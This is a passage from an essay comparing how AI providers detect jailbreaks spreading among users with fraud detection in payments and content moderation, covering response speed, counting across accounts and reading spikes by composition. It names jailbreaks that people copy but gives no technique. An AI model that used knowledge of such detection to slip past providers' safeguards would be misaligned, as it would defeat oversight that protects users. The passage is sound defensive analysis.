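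Speed matters even more in a safety cascade than in payment fraud or content moderation. A bank can refund a payment and a video platform can take down a copy of a video, but an AI provider can't take back an answer that a user has already read. Stripe's one-hour model updates were a great improvement for its merchants, but an hour would be slow against a jailbreak that people are copying.

Other lessons don't depend on chargebacks or prices, so they carry over more easily. Counting across accounts and judging a spike by its composition as well as its size both work for prompts as they do for cards. AI providers may even have an advantage, because they have the whole conversation and can reread it once they know what to look for, while a card network sees little more than an amount, a shop and a card number.
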